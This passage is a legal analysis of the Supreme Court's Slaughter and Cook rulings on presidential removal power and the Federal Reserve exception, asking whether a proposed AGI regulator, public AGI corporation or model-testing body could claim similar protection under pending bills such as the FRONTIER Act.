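Roberts did discuss the Fed's structure earlier in the Supreme Court's *Cook* opinion, when he was deciding what "cause" means. He noted that the Fed sets its own budget and consists largely of privately owned banks, whose representatives help to set policy. He used these facts to interpret the statute and did not say that the Constitution requires them. Kavanaugh used the older language, quoting the Government's repetition of the *Wilcox* sentence.

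The early banks offer a good argument that structure should matter, because they owed their independence to private ownership. Robert Morris, who managed the Continental Congress's finances, wanted the Bank of North America to support public credit "by the ties of private interest". Roberts wrote that Congress had realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by putting the power to create money elsewhere.

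This also helps to answer one of the majority's complaints about independent agencies. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that freeing an agency from the President does not free it from politics, because the agency often becomes more dependent on Congress. He cited a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor. The Fed is less open to this complaint than most agencies because it needs no yearly appropriation, and neither the President nor Congress chooses the five Reserve Bank presidents who vote on interest rates. An agency that the President could not control but Congress could defund would not have this defense.

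As with the *Wilcox* sentence, the difficulty is that the governors hold public offices. In 1928 the Court described only the Reserve Banks as "private corporations in which the government has an interest". Sotomayor asked whether quasi-private status was still relevant, and the majority did not reply. Quasi-private status probably helps a claim without being sufficient, and whether it is necessary is unsettled.

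### Protection from political interference

Sotomayor, a critic of the exception, gives it the broadest reading. She agreed with Roberts that the founders thought some government functions should be free from political interference, and that Congress may adapt this tradition to a more complex economy. But she could not see why the tradition should apply only to agencies that influence monetary policy.

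On this reading, the FTC should have won. Its defenders argued that it must be free from "the suspicion of partisan direction". Roberts rejected that argument in *Slaughter*, replying that if independence were so critical, it was hard to see why the President should have any role in removals. But in *Cook*, released the same day, he accepted the same argument about money, relying on Hamilton's warning that mere "suspicion" of political manipulation could ruin a national bank.

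Justice Gorsuch, who joined the *Slaughter* majority, also doubted that expertise removes politics from policy. He suggested in his concurrence that even technical experts nearly always have to choose between competing values. The three *Slaughter* dissenters might well accept a broad principle, but a claimant would need two more votes, and no justice in the majority has endorsed such a principle.

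### Is economic danger a fifth ground?

Several justices warned of the danger of a President controlling interest rates. If such danger were enough on its own to justify a constitutional exception, the agency that insures bank deposits would have a good claim to one, and regulators outside finance might too.

The justices used the danger for other purposes. Kavanaugh used it to explain why the Court should not leave the Fed's status open, then relied on history to answer the constitutional question. Jackson weighed it among the harms a court considers when deciding whether to grant a stay. She cited a brief in which former Treasury Secretaries argued that even the perception of partisan influence over the Fed could be disastrous.

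Thomas objected that the majority's policy arguments for an independent bank "are ultimately arguments against the Constitution". This correctly states the rule in *Slaughter*, where the majority refused to let Congress protect an agency merely because Congress had a good reason to.

Alito doubted that the danger justified deciding early, because the narrow ruling he preferred would not have indicated whether the governors' protection was valid. Sotomayor used Kavanaugh's concern to argue against the majority in *Slaughter*. She argued that ordinary businesses also plan around stable and independent regulators, so if instability counted for the Fed, it should have counted for the FTC.

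Economic danger is therefore best understood as a reason to decide quickly, though it may also have made some justices more willing to accept an imperfect historical match. A claimant whose defeat would not unsettle the markets should expect a stricter historical comparison.

### Barrett's and Sotomayor's questions

In her *Cook* dissent, Justice Barrett asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" She had joined *Slaughter*, whose rule would cover the Fed whenever it fines a bank. She also asked whether the Fed is unique or whether history might support other exceptions.

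The majority's best answer is that the First Congress both recognised the President's removal power in 1789 and chartered the First Bank in 1791, apparently without seeing a conflict. If early practice shows the limits of executive power as well as its content, setting interest rates would fall outside the removal rule, and the Fed would need no exception for that work.

Roberts used similar reasoning in a footnote to the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* opinion. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice Marshall had written that the President could not remove a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia at will. Roberts explained that these officials used the District's judicial power rather than the President's power.

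This answer works well for interest rates but badly for fines, which *Slaughter* plainly treats as executive. Kavanaugh's appeal to long practice is more useful for fines. He relied on two concurring opinions from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Those opinions gave weight to how Congress and Presidents had long dealt with each other, and no President had tried to dismiss a Fed governor before 2025. But the FTC is only a year younger than the Fed, and Roberts rejected a "practice-makes-perfect" theory of congressional power in *Slaughter*, so long practice seems to count only when it has roots in the early republic.

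As for other exceptions, *Slaughter* left room for them but identified no others of the same kind, and *Cook* adds none.

Sotomayor's main question was "How close is close enough for a historical analogue of this kind?" A defender would point to *Rahimi*, the gun case from which Roberts borrowed his method. Under *Rahimi*, judges compare why and how the old and new laws restrict people. The Fed's reason for independence closely matches that of the early banks, but its means of securing it match only loosely. *Rahimi* doesn't establish how large a difference is too large.

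She also asked why only money should qualify. The majority could answer that the early Congresses chose independence for money but left diplomacy, the army and the Treasury under the President. On this answer, the exception depends on what Congress did in 1791 and 1816, whether or not money is more important than nuclear safety. That makes the exception easier to limit, but it also means that a danger nobody knew about in 1816 can't justify a new exception, however serious it is.

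### Executive Order 14215

The White House adopted its own version of the monetary-policy reading before the Court said anything. On 18 February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which brought independent agencies under closer presidential supervision. The order required them to send significant regulations to the White House budget office for review before publishing them, and it barred their staff from advancing a legal position for the United States that contradicted the President or the Attorney General.

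The order exempted the monetary policy of the Board of Governors and the FOMC, but it applied to the Board's supervision and regulation of banks. It gave no similar exemption to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the other agencies it covered. Trump thus treated the Fed as independent only in monetary policy. Monetary policy is hard to separate from bank regulation in practice, because a rule on how much capital a bank must hold also affects how much it can lend.

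In *Cook*, the majority protected the governors whatever work they are doing. The order may still be valid, because it concerns presidential direction, not dismissal. The order and the ruling could conflict if the Board refused to submit a bank rule for review. In *Collins*, the Court said that disobeying an order is generally a cause for removal. Under *Cook*, a President would also have to show that the refusal made a governor unfit for office, and a governor who honestly doubted that the order was lawful would have a decent defence. No court has settled whether such a refusal would justify removal. Other protected officials could face the same problem if a President may direct part of their work.

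### The credit union regulators

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has made the most direct attempt to share the Fed's exception. It charters, supervises and insures credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. Trump fired two of its three board members, Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka, in April 2025.

A trial judge reinstated Harper and Otsuka to the NCUA board in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Harper v. Bessent* opinion compares the NCUA to the Fed because the NCUA regulates credit unions, can penalise them and serves as their lender of last resort. An appeals court suspended the ruling within days. In September, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Harper and Otsuka, 2025) asked the Supreme Court to take the case early and argued that the NCUA board follows "the same distinct historical tradition" as the Fed. The justices declined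 in November, which left the case with the appeals court, according to American Banker's *SCOTUS denies petition to immediately hear NCUA board case*.

After *Slaughter* and *Cook*, the two former NCUA board members asked the appeals court to move quickly. They argued that Congress had modelled the agency on the Fed and restructured it in 1978 to give it the same kind of independence, Banking Dive reported. They named chartering, supervision and providing cash as functions the two agencies share. The Justice Department opposed the request, saying it was "still sorting out how to proceed".

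The claim has some merit under the structural reading, because credit unions, rather than yearly appropriations, fund the NCUA, and they own the stock of its emergency lending facility. But the NCUA does not set monetary policy, and none of the three functions it shares with the Fed has a clear model in the First or Second Bank. Chartering is a particularly weak example, because the Comptroller of the Currency, not the Fed, charters national banks. It is also hard to argue that an agency modeled in 1978 on an institution from 1913 continues a tradition from 1791. If copying the Fed were enough, Congress could avoid *Slaughter* by redesigning the FTC.

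Harper and Otsuka's statute also may not protect board members from removal in the first place. It gives them six-year terms but does not say that the President needs cause to dismiss them. Roberts wrote in a *Cook* footnote that, without some protection from removal, a term of years is only a maximum. The Court did infer protection for the War Claims Commission in *Wiener*, but that decision relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has now overruled.

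They also read *Cook* more broadly than its wording on reinstatement. Roberts wrote that a court may keep a removed "Governor" in office during a lawsuit, and in their filing they replaced that word with "[federal officer]". The broader reading is possible, but Cook never left her post, whereas they have been out of theirs since July 2025. Trump's choice for chair has since taken office, ending a short period in which the NCUA had no board members, according to Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*. Harper's term ends in April 2027, so even a victory might bring him little more than back pay.

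### The FDIC and the other cases

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits, handles failed banks and helps to prevent panics, and it is funded by premiums from banks. Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove*, includes it among the agencies that *Slaughter* directly affects, which suggests that neither economic importance nor independent funding is enough to qualify for the exception.

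That seems correct. Neither early bank insured deposits at other banks, and the FDIC does not control the money supply. The President appoints three of its five directors to six-year terms, again without a clause requiring cause for removal. The other two are the Comptroller and the head of the CFPB, and he can already dismiss both at will.

The readings would treat the four bodies as follows:

| Reading | Federal Reserve | NCUA | FDIC | FTC |
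|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from the early banks | Qualifies | Weak claim, through the Fed | No clear forerunner | Fails |
| Monetary policy | Qualifies | Fails, though it lends to credit unions | Fails | Fails |
| Quasi-private structure | Qualifies in part | Qualifies in part | Weak claim, from its funding | Fails |
| Protection from political interference | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

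Other dismissed officials have sought different exceptions. In *Slaughter*, Cathy Harris of the MSPB and Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB filed briefs arguing that their boards differ from the FTC because they mostly judge cases. The final ruling in both officials' cases came from the appeals court in Washington, which held in December 2025 that the two boards use enough executive power to make their members' protection from removal invalid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The Supreme Court later let the ruling against Harris stand.

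No court appears to have extended the Federal Reserve exception to another body since June 2026, and the NCUA claim still seems undecided. More attempts to extend it are likely. Law professor Steven Schwinn warned soon after *Cook* that the decision could lead to new clashes over other agencies (Schwinn, in *Future Of Fed Independence Shaky After Justices' Ruling*).

### A checklist for a new claimant

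It is safest to assume that a claimant needs both an early forerunner and a similar function, because Roberts and Kavanaugh relied on the two together. The claimant should be able to answer yes to the first four questions below, and a yes to the fifth would help.

1. Does the statute expressly limit the President's power to dismiss the body's leaders?
2. Did an early Congress put a similar function largely outside the President's control?
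3. Can the body explain that early choice by a principle too narrow to cover the FTC?
4. Are its powers over private parties closely tied to the historical function?
5. Does it have its own funding and some leaders whom neither the President nor Congress chooses?

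## Could an AGI regulator, operator or testing body claim the exception?

The main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 seem to fail the first item on that checklist. They give their powers to Cabinet secretaries or to officials who work for them, and apparently do not limit the President's power to dismiss these officials. An AGI authority with removal protection is therefore still hypothetical, but the bills show which powers Congress would probably give it.

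### Who would run the proposed bodies?

The earliest of these proposals came closest to creating an independent agency. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework that proposed an "independent oversight body" to license and audit companies that build advanced AI models. They did not say who would appoint its leaders or who could remove them.

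Two years later the same senators proposed a testing programme inside the Department of Energy (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Secretary of Energy run the programme. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

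Most other proposals rely on the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* proposed an AI safety office and a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, takes a similar approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

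Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office rests on a single line in the bill's definitions. That line doesn't protect the Under Secretary from removal, and an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them too.

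By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, and three House members had released a draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

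Some bills are narrower. In June the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill that would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Secretary appoints the center's director through the Under Secretary. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a plan to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in an emergency. Senate negotiators have also worked on a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

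Few politicians have asked for a new agency, though Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the White House told Congress earlier in 2026 to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI".

Quartz (2026) reported in June that the AI company Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or delay dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves much of the testing to independent evaluators. According to The Next Web, a draft bill from the company that Politico published in October would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would revise parts of the draft.

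Meanwhile, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary reviews of advanced models. It also called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate cybersecurity work, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing regime in practice.

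In December a White House task force on superintelligence gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The people who run this system work for the President, and an executive order could not give them lasting protection from removal because the President could revoke the order.

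No court has ruled on removal protection for an AI agency, so the conclusions below are inferences from *Slaughter*, *Cook* and older cases.

### A regulator that licenses models

Suppose Congress created an AGI regulator with five members, whom the President could dismiss only for neglect or misconduct. It would write safety rules, license models, decide disputes and fine companies. Its powers would closely match the FTC's:

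| Power | FTC | AGI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Defines "unfair or deceptive" practices | Defines an acceptable level of risk |
| Investigating | Demands records from businesses | Demands code, training data and access to models |
| Deciding cases | Orders a company to change its conduct | Refuses, suspends or revokes a licence |
| Going to court | Sues for penalties and refunds | Sues to collect fines or stop a release |
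| Acting in an emergency | Asks a court for an injunction | Might halt training or use by its own order |

Any of these powers over private companies would probably bring the regulator under *Slaughter*'s test. Anthropic's draft requires the regulator to go to court before blocking a model. That would protect developers, but it would not protect the regulator's members from removal, because suing for the government is also executive work.

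The regulator might also make larger policy choices than the FTC does. The U.S. House of Representatives text treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. It counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Someone would have to decide how much benefit justifies such a risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", but *Slaughter* set no minimum amount of executive power. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models improve.

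An AGI regulator's best historical argument may be that an early Congress gave the safety testing of a dangerous new machine, the steamboat, to people whom the President did not appoint. Steamboat boilers often exploded, and in 1838 Congress required regular inspections. Federal district judges chose the inspectors, and owners needed the inspectors' certificates to operate lawfully.

But the steamboat inspectors were minor officials who examined one boat at a time and did not write rules for the industry. Article II expressly allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers, so the inspectors' appointment by judges shows little about the leaders of a national agency. The 1838 Act also came almost fifty years after the First Congress and did not limit anyone's removal. In 1852 Congress strengthened the system and put it under supervising inspectors whom the President appointed with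 Senate consent. This history might support an exception for someone who tests individual models, but it offers little support for one covering a board that sets rules for every developer.

The regulator also could not claim the exception based on the danger of AGI or the need for expertise, for the same reason that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot claim it on such grounds.

Congress could try to protect a less senior official instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would be an inferior officer if that appointment was valid. *Perkins* upheld removal protection for a naval engineer whom a department head had appointed. But an Under Secretary who writes the national rules for AI developers has too much say over policy to fit *Seila Law*'s exception for inferior officers. Even a protected Under Secretary would work for a Commerce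 Secretary whom the President could dismiss.

Congress could also move the regulator's judging into a specialist court like the Tax Court. Its judges would hear appeals over licences but would not write rules or bring cases. *Slaughter* did not decide whether such judges can be protected from removal, so protecting them has a better chance of being upheld than protecting the whole regulator. The court would guard mainly against a President who wanted to punish a disfavoured company. If a President pressed the regulator to approve a dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to appeal. The court could overturn the approval only if Congress let someone else challenge it, and that person would need a concrete injury to sue.

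### A public corporation that runs AGI

A government operator has a more interesting claim. Suppose Congress chartered a corporation that owned data centres and AGI models, sold services to agencies and businesses, funded itself from its earnings and had no authority over other developers. Its lawyers could argue that it resembled the First Bank more than the Federal Reserve does. Like the First Bank, it would have influence only through its own dealings, in this case by deciding how much AI to supply and at what price.

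This argument avoids Justice Thomas's objection to the Fed's regulatory powers. The corporation could argue that managing property is not executive power and that the rule in *Slaughter* therefore does not apply. It would not need to call its work monetary policy.

An AGI corporation whose directors the President appointed would differ from the First Bank, which was privately run and mostly privately owned. The corporation would be a public body managing public property. Two cases about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, show why calling it a corporation would not change that.

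In *Lebron* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak for refusing to show his political work on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so he had to show that Amtrak was part of the government. The statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. The Court held that Congress could decide Amtrak's status under ordinary statutes but not under the Constitution. Amtrak's public purposes and government-controlled board made it part of the government, so the First Amendment applied.

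The second case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), concerned the division of government power. Congress had given Amtrak a role in setting performance standards that affected freight railways, which argued that a private corporation could not have such power. The Court ruled that Amtrak was a governmental body for this purpose too. It noted that the government owned most of Amtrak's stock, paid it large subsidies and chose most of its directors, and that the executive branch believed the President could dismiss those directors without cause.

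Neither Amtrak case decided whether Congress could protect a corporation's directors from dismissal. *Free Enterprise Fund* came closer, because it concerned the board that oversees auditors, which Congress had called a private non-profit corporation. Both sides accepted, citing *Lebron*, that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down its members' two layers of protection from dismissal. The case shows that incorporation alone would not preserve such protection for the leaders of an AGI authority. But the board regulated auditors, so the case does not settle whether Congress could protect the directors of a corporation that regulates nobody.

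An older decision deals more directly with a public operator. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a government corporation that runs dams and sells electricity. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed its chairman, Arthur Morgan, after Morgan accused his fellow directors of misconduct and refused to give Roosevelt evidence. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940). The court reasoned that the TVA, unlike the FTC, did not judge private disputes, and called it "predominantly an administrative arm of the executive department".

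The reasoning in *Morgan* counts against an AGI operator. The judges treated the TVA's lack of regulatory work as a reason to put it under the President, even though the law then still allowed an independent FTC. This is consistent with *Myers*, where the dismissed postmaster also regulated nobody. However, *Morgan* does not bind the Supreme Court, and the TVA's statute did not give its directors the kind of protection FTC commissioners had.

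The corporation could avoid these cases by following the First Bank more closely. If private investors owned most of it and had the permanent right to choose most of its directors, it would probably not be part of the government under *Lebron*, and the President would have no power to dismiss those directors, so it would not need the Federal Reserve exception. But shareholders would then control a government-backed AGI project, which many supporters of a public project would want to avoid.

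A privately controlled corporation also could not safely take on regulatory powers later. After the Supreme Court sent the railway case back in 2015, an appeals court struck down the law in 2016 because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the standards it helped set for other railways. Letting an AGI corporation license its competitors would raise the same problem, whether its owners were public or private.

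### The national security objection

The President could also argue that an independent AGI operator would interfere with his constitutional role as commander in chief, because advanced AI is useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill calls for classified testing and asks for options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks). A nationalized superintelligence project would be hard to describe as an ordinary commercial service.

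History also supports presidential control more strongly here than it does for money, because the First Congress left the army and diplomacy under the President. In a footnote to *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court recounted George Washington's complaint about the "vital and inherent Principle of Delay" when committees of Congress ran the Revolutionary War. He later criticised the old Congress for its lack of secrecy. A protected board that ran a military AGI system would recreate the arrangement he disliked.

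Secrecy would also give the President practical power. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution. If an AGI operator's work were classified, a President might be able to deny its leaders the clearances they needed without formally dismissing them. *Egan* concerned one worker's clearance at a naval facility, so it is unclear whether the ruling would let a President shut out the head of an agency this way.

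The best reply is that Congress has before put a technology of great military importance under a civilian board whose members were protected from removal. In 1946 it took the wartime bomb project from the Army and gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members had the same protection as FTC commissioners. The Commission owned the country's supply of nuclear fuel and made its bombs.

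That precedent is weaker than it appears. Congress wrote the 1946 Act when *Humphrey's Executor* was good law, and practice from that period did not preserve the FTC's removal protection. The Act also let the President order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and it required him to approve weapons production every year. Congress abolished the Commission in the 1970s, and its weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at will.

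The Constitution also gives Congress power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Congress could refuse to pay for a military AGI system or forbid particular uses of it, and those limits would apply whoever led the project. The national security objection is therefore strongest against a board that could refuse lawful presidential orders during a conflict, and weaker against a corporation that did only civilian work. Such a corporation would still face the problems of ownership and executive power.

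### A body that tests and reports

A body that only tests models and reports to Congress probably does not need the Federal Reserve exception. Its work would fit *Buckley*'s category of gathering information to help Congress legislate, which *Slaughter* left outside the removal rule. A testing office could also belong to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The President cannot remove its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. Congress can do so by joint resolution, on grounds that include inefficiency and neglect of duty.

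Such an office would depend on Congress instead. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions from the 1970s, was outside the President's control but still closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it.

CAISI already tests models, but it is part of the Commerce Department and has worked with developers that volunteer. The bills to make it permanent would keep it in the department. To make the testing independent, Congress would have to move it elsewhere, or at least separate it from the officials who enforce the law.

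The testing body would be most likely to lose its protection if its findings had legal effect. If a developer could not release a model until the body certified it as safe, the body would be deciding what the developer could lawfully do rather than giving advice, even if the decision were called a test result.

Congress might try to avoid this by having the Commerce Secretary make the final decision based on the body's report. The Court did not discuss that arrangement in *Slaughter*, but it considered a similar one in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A budget law required the Comptroller General to calculate spending cuts and report them to the President, who had to order them without changes. The Court held that the Comptroller General was carrying out the law, and struck down this part of it because Congress could remove him.

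*Bowsher* suggests that the Commerce Secretary would need a real choice about whether to follow a testing body's report. A President could then tell the Secretary to ignore an alarming result. The independent testers could not prevent a bad decision, but they could make it more embarrassing by informing Congress and, if the law allowed publication, the public.

Private evaluators have a related form of independence, because the President cannot dismiss the head of a private laboratory. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if, for example, its testing plan was misleading or it lost its independence from the AI industry. If courts treated the Act's list of grounds as complete, it would work a little like for-cause protection. But the list also includes using testing methods that new technology has made obsolete, and evaluators could easily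 be accused of that in such a fast-moving field. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see more than outsiders, but they would work under officials whom the President could dismiss.

### One bill, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 is a good example because it mostly concerns testing but includes a few enforcement powers. The table shows how a court would probably treat each clause if Congress kept the bill's text but replaced the Secretary of Energy with a five-member board that had the FTC's former protection from removal. These assessments are inferences, since no court has considered the bill.

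| Section | What it provides | Effect on the board's protection |
|---|---|---|
| 3(1) | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The board may propose a new definition, but Congress must enact it. | Probably safe. The board only makes a proposal. |
| 4(a) | Developers must take part and hand over code, training data and model weights when asked. | Doubtful. Congress can gather information, but here a refusal has legal consequences. |
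| 4(b) | Nobody may release a covered model without obeying section 4(a). | Probably fatal if the board decides who has complied. |
| 4(c) | Violators pay at least $1 million for each day. | Fatal if the board imposes the fine or sues for it. |
| 5(b)(1)–(4) | The programme tests models, simulates attacks and reports results to developers. | Safe if the results are only information. |
| 5(b)(5)–(6) | It recommends ways to contain risky models and helps to develop standards. | Safe while the recommendations are optional. |
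| 5(b)(7)–(8) | It advises on superintelligence, including possible nationalization. | Very safe as advice to Congress. |
| 5(c) | It sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates it every year. | Very safe. |
| 5(d) | It ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. | No help. A temporary board can still exercise executive power. |

The deployment ban in section 4(b) applies only to developers that have not taken part or have not supplied the requested material. It does not depend on how a model performs, so a developer could apparently release one that failed every test. The board would still have power over private companies, because it could demand a model's weights, and a developer that refused would lose the right to release the model.

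The bill does not specify who would collect the daily fines. If the Justice Department had to go to court to collect them, the fines might not count as one of the board's powers. That would solve only part of the problem, because the board's demands would still trigger the deployment ban.

The definition clause shows a safer way to give a board influence. Under the bill, the board could draft a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which normally needs the President's signature. Congress could treat proposed safety standards the same way, although it would have to vote again whenever the technology made them outdated.

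A safer version of the bill would leave sections 5(b) and 5(c) with the board and give section 4 to the Secretary of Energy. The board could ask developers for access, but the Secretary would decide whether to compel it and the Justice Department would sue. This version would have a good chance of surviving under *Slaughter*, and its defenders would not need to compare the board to a central bank. Its main weakness is that a President who did not want a model tested could tell the Secretary not to demand access.

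Congress could reduce that risk by subpoenaing material from developers and passing it to the board. A company might resist, and enforcing a congressional subpoena in court can take months or years, which is long compared with the time between AI releases. The board would also need security clearances for the classified tests that section 5(b) requires, and the executive branch would normally grant those.

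## Could Congress copy the Federal Reserve's structure, or give it the AGI job?

Congress could try to extend the Fed's protection to an AGI authority in two ways. It could create a new authority structured like the Fed, with privately owned bodies under a public board, or it could give the work to the Fed itself.

### What people have proposed

The published proposal closest to the first design is in Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy Summary* (2026). It describes a Federal AI Safety Commission that would certify the most capable AI models and have seven members, 14-year terms and its own funding. In the full version, AIpolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, the commission would also enforce safety standards. Lumiere labels the plan draft 0.09 and calls it a starting point for negotiation. The commission resembles the Board of Governors, but the plan seems to include nothing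 like the twelve Reserve Banks. Nobody appears to have published a serious proposal for a full copy, in which AI companies would own the lower tier.

The better-known proposals are modeled on bodies other than the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under his plan, independent experts would review AI models and the industry would pay, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

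Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. In July 2026 the industry and the administration seemed close to agreeing on this model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft executive order, but that work on it stalled. An order alone might not have achieved much, because the SEC has no obvious power to make AI developers join such a body.

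### A Federal Reserve for AI

To copy the Fed in full, Congress might create several AI institutes, each covering a sector such as health, energy or finance. AI developers and companies that rent out computing power would have to buy stock in the institutes, as national banks had to buy stock in the Reserve Banks. These firms would also elect most of the institutes' directors. The institutes would test models, and a seven-member public board would supervise the institutes. A committee of the seven board members and five institute presidents would decide which models developers could release. Levies on the industry would pay for the system.

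Organizing AI bodies by sector would make more sense than organizing them by region. Carter Glass described the Reserve Banks as "independent but affiliated banks" with responsibility for local affairs, and banking in 1913 was largely local. A developer can release a model everywhere at once, so a regional AI body would have few local affairs to manage.

A statute could copy much of the Fed's design, but the parts it could copy would help least in court:

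| Feature of the Fed | Can a statute copy it? | How much would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven governors with staggered 14-year terms | Yes | Little. FTC commissioners also had fixed, staggered terms. |
| Removal only "for cause" | Yes | The claim needs it, but it is also the clause that challengers would attack. |
| Income outside yearly appropriations | Partly, through levies | A little |
| Private owners of the lower tier | Yes | Perhaps, because the Court once called the Fed "quasi-private" |
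| Private representatives who vote on policy | For some decisions | Perhaps, but it raises new constitutional objections |
| Control of monetary policy | Not in an AI body | A great deal |
| A forerunner in the early republic | No | The claim probably fails without it |
| More than a century before any attempted dismissal | No | Some, as evidence of settled practice |

The main problem is that the AI institutes have no historical forerunner. The Congressional Research Service reads *Slaughter* and *Cook* together as a sign that the Court may look for founding-era examples when other officials claim protection from removal. The institutes could only argue that they resemble the Fed, which resembles the early banks. The former credit union regulators' claim has the same weakness.

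Supporters of the design could still cite *Wilcox*, where the Court described the Fed's structure first. But the Court called that structure unique, which would no longer be true if Congress copied it. It is hard to see why the Court would treat the copy as a reason to extend the exception.

The AI institutes' funding would also differ from the Fed's, because they would depend on money from the companies they regulate. Such levies are probably constitutional. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld quarterly payments that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecom companies to subsidise phone and internet service, because Congress had set adequate limits.

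AI developers could still fight over how to divide a levy, including whether it should depend on revenue, computing power or the number of models they release. The private body that regulates horse racing faced a similar dispute when it based its fees partly on prize money. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, challenged a bill of about $2 million, and in April 2026 a judge found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

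### How much power could the private institutes have?

Private ownership makes the design look more like the Fed, but it also creates a legal problem that an ordinary agency does not have. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help carry out federal law only if it remains subordinate to a government agency.

The arrangement in *Consumers' Research* meets this test. A private company helped the FCC calculate what each telecom company owed. According to the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect, and because the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

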